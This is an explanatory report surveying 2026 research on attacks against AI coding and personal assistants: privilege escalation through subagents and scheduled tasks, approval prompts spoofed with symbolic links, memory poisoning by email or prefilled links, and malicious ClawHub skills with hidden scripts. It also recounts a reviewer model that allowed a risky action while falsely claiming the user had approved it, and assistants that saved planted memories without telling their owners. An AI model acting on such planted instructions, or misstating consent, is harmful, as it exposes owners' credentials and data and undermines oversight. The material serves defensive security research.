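Li and colleagues examined Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi CLI, Aider, OpenCode, Cline, Goose, Pi-mono, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. Their analysis program confirmed 282 sources of context across these 12 assistants and paired them into 1,761 candidate paths from a less privileged source to a more privileged one. It tested each path in two runs. In the first, it planted an instruction for the assistant to copy a message into the more privileged source. For the second, it deleted the original instruction, restarted the assistant with an unrelated task and checked whether the copied message affected the assistant's behaviour.

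With GPT-5.5, 1,034 of the 1,761 paths passed both runs, and with GPT-5.4 mini, 1,028 did. OpenClaw had the most candidate paths, 468, of which 222 worked with GPT-5.5. Claude Code had 51, of which 31 worked with Claude Opus 4.6. These counts partly reflect how many sources each harness loads, so they are a poor way to rank the products by danger.

The copied messages asked for something harmless, such as a greeting in the reply, which a model has little reason to refuse. The test therefore shows that the paths exist, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model would follow a harmful instruction that arrived through them. On the other hand, the researchers used one simple template, and a patient attacker could tune the wording for each path. They tested versions from around April 2026, and newer versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline are meant to reduce the problem.

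In *When Context Gets Root*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested harmful orders. They call the attack "instruction privilege escalation" and mostly study the message-role kind. Their main method uses delegation, in which an assistant hands part of a job to a second copy of the model, called a subagent. The harness gives the subagent its task as a user message, so if the first assistant copied the task from a stranger's file, the stranger's words have the same standing as a request from the owner.

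The researchers set 13 goals, including stealing a key, deleting a database and opening a machine to remote control. They placed the attack in the files of a small software project that the assistant was asked to set up, and allowed up to ten attempts per goal. For comparison, they first tried three older injection methods that left the hostile text at tool level. Delegation reached all 13 goals on every harness with full access, and also with an automatic reviewer checking each action on the harnesses that offered one.

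| Harness and model | Goals reached by the best older method | Success per attempt through delegation | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 61.7% | Not offered |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 64.9% | Not offered |
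| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 72.5% | Not offered |

The rates are based on few attempts, since the researchers generally stopped once they reached a goal, so the small rise for Claude Code under review is probably not meaningful.

How much of the effect comes from the label is less certain. In one case Codex read a request to start a server, inspected the code, found a back door and refused. A subagent that received the request as a user message started the server without inspecting the code, so it may have complied partly because it knew less. The automatic reviewer provides better evidence. In a similar test it rated the action as high risk but allowed it on the grounds that "the user explicitly approved this exact action", although the user had not approved it.

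The same paper also placed hostile text at system level by installing a custom subagent. When the subagent's instructions stated the malicious purpose openly, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of goal, harness and permission setting, and Claude Code refused every time. When the instructions pointed to a separate script containing the malicious code, the attack succeeded in all 117. System-level placement evidently didn't make every model follow openly harmful instructions, and hiding the malicious code accounted for much of the attack's success.

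The variant that matters most to a household uses scheduled tasks. An assistant that reads a hostile file can store a prompt for later, and the harness then delivers it as if the owner had typed it. This attack achieved all 13 goals on Claude Code with full access, and on Codex and Qwen Code with the reviewer switched on.

These were programming assistants working on software projects, so the percentages don't apply directly to a program that files household papers, though the weakness in automatic review may well carry over. Anthropic is making automatic approval the default for many Cowork users, with a check that screens actions for signs of prompt injection. Neither study tested that check, but any reviewer that infers the owner's consent from the conversation can go wrong if the harness has labelled a stranger's words as the owner's.

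### What an approval prompt may leave out

Returning approvals to the owner helps only if the prompt describes the action correctly. *GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, describes a case in which the prompt often did not. A software project contains a symbolic link with the name of an ordinary settings file. The link points to a sensitive file outside the project, such as the list of keys that can log in to the computer remotely. The project's setup notes ask for a change to the "settings". The user sees a request to edit a harmless file, but the edit changes the sensitive one.

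Wiz tried this on six programming assistants.

| Assistant | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the write | Fixed |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | Rejected the report; later versions show a warning |
| Cursor | A proposed edit with the link's name | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's path | Fixed |
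| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged, no fix announced |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the write | Acknowledged, no fix announced |

In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified the file as a symbolic link to Claude's settings, but the prompt showed only the harmless-looking name. Ruth would need to know about the link in such a case.

Anthropic replied to Wiz in February that the case fell outside its threat model, because the user had confirmed trust in the directory and then approved the edit. In July it added that a warning about links had shipped on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. That appears to conflict with Wiz's account, which lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. Both sides agree that current versions warn the user.

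Adversa AI's earlier *SymJack* (2026) used the same trick to turn data into configuration. The user approves a shell command that appears to copy a video file. The "video" contains configuration text, and the destination is a link to the assistant's configuration file. The next time the assistant starts, the new configuration launches a program the attacker chose. Writing the file through a shell command also avoided the warnings that some assistants show when their own file-editing tools are used. The attack worked on Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, GitHub Copilot CLI, Grok Build and Codex.

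The vendors were less receptive this time. OpenAI and Google declined the report because the user approves the copy, although Google had just fixed the flaw that Wiz reported in Antigravity. Cursor treated the report as a duplicate. Anthropic rejected it as out of scope, but Adversa AI found that the next version of Claude Code warned about some of these writes. GitHub and xAI had not replied by late May.

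Wiz and Adversa AI both sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger, but their main argument is sound, because approval means little if the prompt names the wrong file. The assistants' vendors reasonably argue that someone who runs an assistant on a stranger's project has taken a risk. That argument is much weaker for a shared folder, where the owner confirms trust once and other people keep adding files.

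The fix is fairly simple. The harness should find the real destination before it asks the owner, show that destination in the prompt, and write nothing until the owner has answered. It should do the same for shell commands that copy or move files.

### Ruth asks for a summary

Anyone who sends Colin a document can end up placing a file in the folder he shares with Ruth. Suppose the care agency emails him an archive with its brochure and some forms, and he unpacks it there. The sync program copies everything to Ruth's laptop. That evening she asks her assistant to summarise what's new.

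The harness may begin by listing the file names, which are themselves text from outside the family. The assistant then opens the brochure, and its contents enter the context as data. If the brochure contains a hostile instruction, the model may well ignore it. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker could also gain access to Ruth's mailbox.

The archive might also contain an instruction file in a subfolder. A harness that behaves like the tested version of Claude Code would load that file as soon as the assistant read a form in the same subfolder, and the agency's text would then have the same authority as a request from Ruth.

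Text in the brochure could also cause the assistant, while summarizing it, to add a line to the folder's instruction file. That line would remain even if Ruth deleted the brochure. The sync program would also copy it to Colin's computer, where his own assistant, if he uses one, might load it. If a line reaches the assistant's persistent memory, it could affect Ruth's tasks that have nothing to do with the folder.

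Anthropic recommends a dedicated working folder and backups. For Ruth, a dedicated folder protects the tax returns she keeps elsewhere, but it doesn't protect her from the brochure if she also shares that folder with Colin. She would do better to keep the shared folder unconnected and copy the documents she wants summarised into a separate folder that only she and the assistant can change. The assistant's instruction and configuration files should be stored where neither the sync program nor the assistant can write to them. The assistant could then no longer tidy the shared folder by itself, and a hostile brochure could still mislead it during the summary, but it would be much harder for the brochure's text to become a standing instruction.

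## Persistent and shared memory

Assistants have several kinds of memory, which differ in who can write to them and when the harness loads them. A line from a hostile brochure does the most damage in a memory that the harness loads for every task.

| Kind of memory | Who writes to it | When the harness loads it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The owner, the model and every tool that returns a result | At each step of the same conversation, until the harness shortens it |
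| Saved facts | Mostly the assistant, unprompted or on request; the owner can edit them | At the start of every session |
| Identity files | The owner and the assistant | At the start of every session |
| Searchable memory database | The assistant, or a separate memory program that extracts facts from conversations | Only when an entry resembles the current request |

OpenClaw keeps its long-term memory in plain text files. MEMORY.md holds saved facts, such as the owner's preferences. Four identity files serve as instructions. SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md cover the assistant's persona and values, USER.md describes the owner, and AGENTS.md sets operating rules. The assistant may rewrite these four files as it learns.

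A searchable database can hold far more than fits in the context, so a program has to choose what to load. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, describe the usual method. The program converts each memory into a vector, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the owner's request in the same way and scores each memory by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

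S(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

Here q is the vector of the request and v is the vector of the memory. The program adds the *k* highest-scoring memories to the context. A false entry in such a database may therefore sit unused for months, while one in MEMORY.md reaches the model in every session.

### One store, several readers

Memory is shared when several products, agents or people read the same store. Memory can also be shared within one assistant. OpenClaw can run scheduled background tasks, such as checking the mailbox every hour, that use the same memory files as its conversations with the owner. An email it reads overnight can therefore influence an answer the next morning.

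Different products can also share a store. Codex and OpenClaw both load a file called AGENTS.md, so they receive the same instructions if their owner runs them in the same directory. Mem0, a memory database that developers can add to an assistant, works with both OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's browser tests, Atlas in its ordinary mode could use information from a page in another tab through chat memory. People also share memory if they synchronise a folder that contains an assistant's instructions, as Ruth and Colin might.

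New America's *AI Agents and Memory* predicts that MCP will make such sharing routine. In its example, a user asks an assistant to find a physical therapist. Later, while the user is applying for disability accommodations, the assistant brings up that request when recommending insurance cover. Information has moved between services without the user's direction, even though no attacker is involved. MCP is only a protocol, so this requires the assistant or a connected service to keep a copy. In practice, it is hard for the user to know which one has it.

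### Poisoning OpenClaw's files

In *Your Agent, Their Asset* (April 2026), Wang and colleagues measured the effects of false memories on OpenClaw. They ran it on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, local files and a Stripe account in test mode. They divided its persistent state into three parts: capability (its skills), identity (the four identity files) and knowledge (what it has learned, mainly in MEMORY.md).

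In six of the 12 harmful outcomes they designed, the assistant sent out private material: login keys, customer records, the owner's location, a passport scan, work emails or psychiatric notes. In the other six, it cancelled subscriptions, refunded customers, permanently deleted emails, wiped its own workspace, or sent an email in the owner's name that ended a contract or gave a stranger control of a cloud account.

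The researchers tested each model on 88 cases, 12 without poisoning and 76 with it. Of the poisoned cases, 24 targeted knowledge, 26 identity and 26 capability. The researchers planted the false content and then, usually in a new session, sent a request that could trigger the harmful action. They counted an attack as successful only if the assistant took the action without asking for confirmation, and averaged the results over five runs.

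| Poisoned part | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |

False knowledge made a dangerous action look routine. In one case, the researchers had OpenClaw record that its owner regularly refunded customers in batches. When a later message asked for the usual refunds, OpenClaw issued them without asking for confirmation, although it had asked before the poisoning. False identity entries changed which destinations it trusted. After the researchers added an attacker's web address to USER.md as the owner's backup location, OpenClaw sent login keys there when asked to back them up. The model treated the destination as approved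 even though it still treated the keys as sensitive.

In the capability example, a skill looked up an internet address as described while its script deleted the workspace in the background. The model's only role in the deletion was starting the script.

False facts led all four models to carry out the harmful action more often when the researchers placed them in the memory file, MEMORY.md, in advance than when they came up earlier in the same conversation. Opus 4.6 carried out the action in 80% of runs with the memory file and 40% with the conversation, and the other three models showed smaller gaps. One likely reason is that a saved note reaches the model without the message that produced it, so the context contains little to cast doubt on it.

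The planted text arrived over Telegram, the channel the owner uses to give orders. An assistant should normally write down what its owner tells it to remember, so it is unsurprising that three of the models accepted nearly every change to MEMORY.md. These tests show how much damage a false memory can do, but they provide little evidence of whether a stranger could plant one.

### Defences, and what file protection costs

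Wang and colleagues tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack success rates. Each one added text for the model to read.

| Defence | No poisoning | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety facts in MEMORY.md | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety principles in AGENTS.md | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
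| A skill with a checklist to use before acting | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist has the model confirm, among other things, that the owner clearly asked for the action and that it can be undone. It worked best, but only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they only installed it, knowledge attacks still succeeded 71.7% of the time and identity attacks 76.2%, because the model didn't open the checklist by itself. Even when loaded, the checklist did little against hidden scripts.

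The researchers also tested what they call file protection on all four models. This is a written instruction in AGENTS.md, rather than a software lock, telling the assistant to show the owner any change to its knowledge or identity files and wait for approval before writing. To measure how much this hindered normal use, they also sent legitimate requests, such as asking the assistant to note a contact's details.

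Without the instruction, the assistant made 87.0% of the malicious changes and all of the legitimate ones. With it, the averages fell to 5.0% and about 6%. Both rates dropped by about 94%, although the paper's abstract claims that protection blocks 97% of malicious changes. The instruction made the assistant more reluctant to write, but hardly any better at telling malicious changes from legitimate ones. With the instruction, Sonnet 4.5 accepted more malicious changes (16.8%) than legitimate ones (13.2%).

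The researchers' conclusion that protection effectively freezes the assistant's ability to learn seems too strong. The assistant had been instructed to propose a change and wait, so many of the missing legitimate changes were probably waiting for an approval that the test did not give. In ordinary use, the owner could approve them. The main drawback would then be a steady stream of approval requests, with the usual risk that the owner stops reading them.

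### One email from a stranger

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether an outsider could plant a memory. Their attacker can only send one email, and doesn't know which model the victim uses or what is already in its memory. The attack has to succeed in three ways: the assistant saves the false memory, its reply doesn't reveal this to the owner, and the memory affects an answer in a later session. Each condition scores 1 or 0, and the end-to-end success rate is the average of their product:

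I<sub>inject</sub> × I<sub>stealth</sub> × I<sub>effective</sub>

The WhisperBench benchmark has 108 cases covering health, money, cybersecurity, false information and disrupted plans. In each, the assistant reads a real mailbox containing one hostile email among harmless ones. In a new session, it then gets an ordinary request to which the false memory is relevant.

The emails came from MemGhost, a system built around a small language model that the researchers trained to write them. They tested its drafts on a simulated assistant and rewarded those that made the assistant save a believable memory without mentioning it in its reply. A draft earned a much higher reward if the memory went into a file that the harness always loads. The researchers used 52 cases for training and tested on the other 56.

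| Model | Background task | Owner asks about mail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |

The two Claude models ran in a personal assistant built with the Claude Code SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making agents, and the GPT-5.4 tests used OpenClaw. The attack worked better when the assistant ran in the background, where it often sends the owner no message. MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98.2% of cases when the owner asked about mail, but it usually revealed the attack by including its reasoning in the reply. Owners have less chance to notice the attack when an assistant leaves its reasoning out.

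Results in the two studies depended heavily on how the order to remember something was delivered. When it came over the owner's channel, GPT-5.4 made every requested change to MEMORY.md. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues put simple, hand-written orders in an email, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 saved none of them. These models could evidently tell an email from an instruction by the owner, at least when the attack looked familiar. With MemGhost's wording, however, GPT-5.4 saved 96.4% of the false memories in background tasks.

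The 87.5% figure probably overstates somewhat how well the attack works. The researchers began with 200 candidate cases and kept those in which the false memory, once in place, changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the same combination that produced the 87.5% figure. They also started with the email already in the mailbox, so spam filters could not stop it, and they left out Claude Opus because of the cost.

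Existing defences did poorly. DataSentinel, a filter for incoming text, missed about 92% of the hostile emails. AgentDoG, which reviews an assistant's actions after a task, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the Claude Code SDK.

Asking the assistant to report what it had checked and done worked better than either. When the owner's message included this request, the attack's end-to-end success rate on OpenClaw fell to 1.8%. The assistant still saved 67.9% of the false memories, so the owner would have to notice the report and delete the entry. On the Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6, the attack still succeeded end to end in 23.2% of cases. The request also doesn't help with background tasks if nobody reads their reports.

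### "Summarize with AI"

Some companies are already trying to plant memories in other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that websites were hiding instructions in buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning.

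*Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a copy of Microsoft's summary, reports over 50 different memory-poisoning prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. In a demonstration with a fictional website, Microsoft clicked a button carrying such a prompt and then found the site listed as a trusted source in the assistant's saved memories. The count covers attempts, so it doesn't show how many assistants saved the entry or how many purchases it influenced. But it shows that memory poisoning appeals to ordinary marketing departments as well as to criminals.

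Filled-in links also make the Telegram tests more relevant to attacks by outsiders, because they put a stranger's words where the owner's own request would go. The assistant then has no separate email or web page to distrust. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* lists two other routes that Microsoft found: text hidden in documents, emails or web pages, and prompts that people are persuaded to paste in themselves. A pasted prompt also reaches the assistant as the owner's own request. The forged web requests that LayerX used against ChatGPT's memory are a separate problem, because a warning about suspicious prompts would not stop them.

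Microsoft advises users to check where a link leads before clicking and to review and delete saved memories regularly, according to The Decoder. A user reviewing memories would notice an entry that openly calls a company trustworthy, but is less likely to notice an invented habit that resembles their real ones, especially after months of accumulated notes.

### How much depends on the model

Wang and colleagues call the weakness "structural rather than model-specific" because poisoning raised the attack success rate of every model they tested. The main objection is that the harness alone cannot be to blame, because the rate in their own tests also depended on the model. On the same harness, with false knowledge, Sonnet 4.5 carried out 89.2% of the harmful actions and Opus 4.6 carried out 44.2%.

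The researchers point out that poisoning still more than tripled the rate for Opus, but this comparison is weaker than it sounds because Opus started from only 10.0%. False knowledge multiplied the rate by 4.4 for Opus and 3.3 for Sonnet, but it added 34.2 percentage points for Opus and 62.5 for Sonnet. Opus therefore looks like the worst affected model by relative increase but the least affected by percentage-point increase.

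The skill tests separate the two explanations better. When the hostile instruction was in a skill's written description, it worked in 75.0% of runs with Sonnet 4.5 and only 3.3% with Opus 4.6. When the harmful code was in a script, it worked in 100% of runs with both. A better model can refuse to follow hostile instructions it reads, but OpenClaw doesn't require the model to read a script before running it. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the script and refused to run it, which lowered the attack's success rate to 77.1%.

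The structural claim is largely right for scripts, and right in a narrower sense for false memories. These assistants can turn text they have read into lasting memory, a form of the context privilege escalation that Li and colleagues describe, and a better model doesn't remove that route. How often an attack succeeds still depends heavily on the model. Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5 against MemGhost, particularly when the owner asked about mail.

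Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also kept GPT-5.4 and changed the harness. In background tasks, attack success rates varied little, from 80.4% on NanoClaw to 82.1% on Hermes Agent and 87.5% on OpenClaw. When a Mem0 database replaced the memory files, the rate was 85.7% on both OpenClaw and Hermes. All of these set-ups let the assistant save what it learns from a stranger's email, so the similar rates are weaker evidence of a structural weakness than they appear. A harness that prevented this in code would be a better test, but neither study included one.

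### Opinions planted through social media

Most of these attacks depend on an instruction to save something, which a filter might learn to recognise. *MEMORY Wins All*, a 2026 paper by Seo, Choi and colleagues for a 2027 conference, avoids this by splitting the attack in two. The attacker posts social media comments that express ordinary opinions and contain no instructions. The attacker also publishes a skill that summarises social media feeds, which the victim has to install.

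The comments carry a hidden statistical mark in their choice of synonyms. The skill looks for the mark and has the assistant save the marked comments as things the assistant observed in the feed. When the owner later asks about the topic, the opinions in those comments are in the assistant's context.

The researchers tested this with OpenClaw on a private copy of a social network. With GPT-5.5, 91.0% of answers to questions about brands, celebrity rumours, politics and public figures matched the planted bias. Without an attack, 41.8% already matched it, because many answers favoured one side by default. Across six smaller or cheaper models, the attack raised the average from 17.9% to 97.9%.

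Comments alone had little effect. In a test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without the skill's special selection and storage, only 11% of answers on average matched the bias, fewer than with no attack. The comments got lost among the others in the feed. The attack therefore depends on getting people to install the skill, which is much harder than sending them an email.

Whether a false memory succeeds also depends on what the model already knows. The researchers planted support for 200 well-known conspiracy claims about historical events, and GPT-5.5 went along with only 28% of them. When they replaced the famous names with invented ones, it went along with 63%. A false memory is most dangerous when the model has nothing to check it against. That is the case for nearly everything about the owner's private life, such as whether Ruth's mother has changed her care agency.

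Ordinary social media content saved to memory can also shift an assistant's answers without any attacker, though the effect is milder. Seo and colleagues had an assistant save summaries of real Reddit discussions on 120 topics. The share of answers that leaned towards a chosen opinion rose from 45.0% with an empty memory to 55.0% with the summaries saved. It reached 73.3% when the assistant saved only the comments that supported that opinion.

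Filters on incoming text caught almost none of the planted comments. A language model that screened for injected instructions flagged seven of 7,000. The researchers therefore moved the check to when the assistant saves a memory, and used GPT-4.1 to look for one-sided content. This caught 82.1% of the planted entries and wrongly flagged 5.6% of 1,000 neutral comments.

The result is promising, but false alarms could be more frequent in practice. An owner's real preferences are one-sided too, so the filter might discard a note that Ruth prefers one grocery shop, and testing it on neutral comments from strangers wouldn't reveal this problem.

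### Choosing which memories to use

Even an accurate memory can cause harm when an assistant applies it to a task where it doesn't belong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave assistants memories of everyday traits, such as impatience, and then had them operate tools with safety settings, such as logging or an approval step. On OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of runs with inappropriate settings rose from 22.9% without memory to 77.1% with it. With GPT-5.1, the share rose from 28.6% to 37.1%.

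They trace this to the way programs search memory. A high similarity score means that a memory is on a topic close to the request, but not that it should influence the answer. They write A(m, x) = 1 if memory *m* is appropriate for request *x*, and 0 if it isn't. A failure occurs when a memory ranks among the top *k* even though A(m, x) = 0.

Their remedy, MemGate, is a small neural network that sits between the database and the model. For each request and candidate memory, it produces a list *g* of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each number in the memory's vector. It multiplies the two lists together, which weakens the parts of the memory that don't suit the task, and then calculates the score again:

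S<sub>gate</sub>(q, v) = q · (v ⊙ g) / (‖q‖ ‖v ⊙ g‖)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists number by number. The gate changes only the ranking, so the model still receives the full text of any memory in the top *k*. The researchers trained the gate on 1,640 artificial examples, each pairing a suitable memory with an unsuitable one.

With MemGate, OpenClaw running GPT-4o-mini drew on memories from an unrelated part of the user's life in 3.5% of answers, down from 27.0%. Harmful requests that a user had made to look innocent with earlier memories succeeded 4.4% of the time, down from 16.8%. A score for useful recall rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and MemGate may matter less for newer ones. Without it, GPT-5.1 drew on unrelated memories in only 2.0% of cases.

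MemGate checks whether a memory suits the task but not who wrote it, and the researchers did not test it on memories planted by outsiders. Suppose a stranger's email has left a note in Ruth's database that invoices from the care agency are already approved. When she asks her assistant to deal with the agency's latest invoice, the note suits the task, so MemGate would probably let it through. MemGate also wouldn't screen a file like MEMORY.md, which the harness loads without a search.

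To assess whether a memory is trustworthy as well as relevant, the harness would have to store its source with its text. It could then use a note from a stranger's email when Ruth asks what the email was about, but ignore it when she asks for a payment to be made. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recommend recording sources and asking the owner to confirm sensitive entries, but they did not build or test such a system.

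SOPGuard already does something similar inside a browser by labeling the origin of whatever the model writes. Memory would be harder, because a single note may combine Ruth's words with a stranger's, and the assistant may rewrite it many times. The cautious rule is to trust a mixed note only as much as its least trusted source. Over time, that could leave Ruth's assistant with many notes that it is allowed to read but not act on.

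## Plugins and skills

Attacking an assistant through a plugin or skill is easier than planting a false memory by email, because the owner chooses to install a stranger's code or instructions. An attacker using email has to trick the assistant into saving the memory.

Plugins, skills and MCP servers all give an assistant new abilities, but they differ in where their code runs and whose permissions it uses.

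| Extension | Where its code runs | Whose rights it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin | In OpenClaw, inside the harness's own process | The harness's, including its access to stored credentials |
| Skill | The model reads the instructions; any scripts run as commands on the assistant's machine | The assistant's, which at home usually means the owner's user account |
| Local MCP server | In a separate program on the owner's machine | The owner's user account |
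| Remote MCP server | On the provider's computers | The provider's, plus any account access the owner has given it |

A single product can combine a plugin with an MCP server. *RADAAR*, a plugin listed on OpenClaw's public marketplace, ClawHub, manages social media. All 94 of its tools forward requests to the vendor's MCP server, so the assistant's owner trusts the vendor both to run code inside OpenClaw and to handle the data that reaches the server.

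A malicious plugin can do harm without the model following any instruction. In September 2026 an attacker published three malicious versions of a legitimate plugin that connects OpenClaw to MemOS, a memory system. According to SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer*, a program hidden in the plugin ran whenever OpenClaw's central process, the gateway, started and each time the plugin recalled a memory for a new request. The program looked for login credentials, and the plugin also exposed the owner's prompts to the attacker.

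The older ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024, were much more limited than skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that they ran on the provider's servers and could perform only the operations listed in a file that OpenAI reviewed. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, and several dozen products now support the format. Skills are easier to write because they are mostly ordinary prose, but they have no fixed list of permitted operations.

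### From publication to removal

An author publishes a skill by uploading a folder that contains any scripts and a file called SKILL.md, which gives the skill's name, description and instructions. During the first wave of attacks, ClawHub accepted uploads from any account more than a week old. A malicious author can imitate a popular skill's name, or use automated accounts to inflate download counts and ratings. One malicious skill reached the top of its category before anyone discovered that it was malicious.

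When installing a skill, the owner approves it mainly based on its description. The owner means to approve only the actions the skill declares, but its instructions can direct the assistant to do anything the assistant is able to do. Li, Wu and colleagues call this mismatch the consent gap. For example, Ruth's bill-filing skill declares that it reads bills and moves them into folders, but her assistant can also send mail from her account. A skill's author can list the tools it may use, but the standard doesn't require a harness to enforce the list. Claude Code applies the list, while Anthropic's Agent SDK ignores it.

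Most known attacks on ClawHub users relied on a fake prerequisite. The skill's instructions list another program that must be installed first, and that program is the malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found this trick in 607 of 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub.

The harness loads installed skills in stages. At startup, it puts every skill's name and description into the system prompt. When a request seems to match a description, the model opens the full instructions, then reads any further files as it needs them. A hostile line in a description therefore reaches the model even if the owner never uses the skill. A skill's author can also word the description to make the model choose the skill as often as possible.

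If the instructions call for a script, the harness runs it and normally gives the model only the output. This is why hostile scripts succeeded so often in the tests of poisoned OpenClaw skills. In December 2025, the research group Cato CTRL demonstrated the problem with a supposed GIF converter whose script downloaded ransomware that encrypted the user's files, while the assistant received a normal result.

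An update can turn a harmless skill into a malicious one, because the owner's approval carries over to whatever the files contain later. The author may have planned this, or someone may have taken over the author's account. A skill can also become malicious without any change to its own files. If one of its scripts downloads the latest version of an outside software package, whoever controls that package decides what runs next time. In a campaign that ran through July 2026, attackers cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but automated accounts can inflate download counts, so the number of victims may be much lower.

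Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't remove the copies people have already installed. The platforms that hosted the July campaign deleted the listings within 12 hours of a warning from Zenity Labs, but copies remained on other sites and on users' machines. The skill standard has no way to disable those copies.

### Why the ClawHub audits disagree

Koi (2026), a security company, examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported on 1 February that 341 were malicious. An OpenClaw assistant helped with the search, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. He attributed 335 of the malicious skills to what appeared to be a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

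The ClawHavoc skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities and Google Workspace integrations, among other things. Another 29 had names that someone looking for ClawHub's own software might type by mistake. On Windows, the skills' fake prerequisites came in a password-protected archive, which kept automated scanners from inspecting the contents. Mac users got Atomic Stealer, rented malware that collects saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and documents.

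Two of the other six skills contained working code for searching a betting market, with a back door hidden in it. An ordinary search opened the back door and gave the attacker control of the computer. Another skill posed as a weather tool and sent the assistant's stored credentials to an outside website.

*ClawdPwned*, an audit for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, found only 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556. Later counts also differ. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) published the ClawHub marketplace's own automated verdicts as of 31 May.

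| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | How it judged them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Researcher checked each finding |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% | OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 8% | Continued scanning by Koi |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | Automated verdicts, nearly all from GPT-5.5 |

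The gap between the first two audits depends on one campaign, ClawHavoc. Without its skills, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.2%, a smaller share than *ClawdPwned* found. The results therefore probably differ because of the audits' dates and samples. Attackers uploaded the ClawHavoc skills in bulk, so a copy of the catalogue made before most of the uploads, or after ClawHub had begun deleting them, would contain few. Some skills that *ClawdPwned* names disguised their installers much as ClawHavoc did, so its sample may have included a small part of the campaign.

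The criteria also differed, but that probably narrowed the gap. Koi mostly counted malware, while *ClawdPwned* also counted things like a tool for manipulating Reddit votes through multiple accounts, which mainly harms people other than the owner.

Copies also inflate the counts. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) removed duplicates from that collection, which left 193 skills, and confirmed malicious intent in 148 of them by manual review. The Chinese security firm Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February. Koi counted fewer eleven days later, so the two firms evidently counted differently.

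The 0.3% figure for May comes after months of takedowns. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, do not offer it as an estimate of how common malicious skills are. ClawHub rated another 25,504 skills, or 37.8%, as suspicious, which means that users should review them before trusting them. A legitimate skill can receive this rating if it has broad access or poor documentation.

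Malicious skills were still getting through. In June 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, disclosed five that ClawHub had not blocked:

- Two posed as trading assistants and led to password-stealing malware for Macs.
- One carried its malware in a file padded with 22 MB of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. JFrog, another security firm, had disclosed it in March, but it was still available in mid-May.
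- One answered financial questions with affiliate links from an online list that its author could change at any time.
- One had assistants pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet as part of a scheme to profit from a new token.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. Palo Alto Networks sells Koi's security product, so the two companies' reports are not commercially independent. Five cases are weak evidence of how common such skills are, but they show which methods got past ClawHub's screening.

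### What remains after removal

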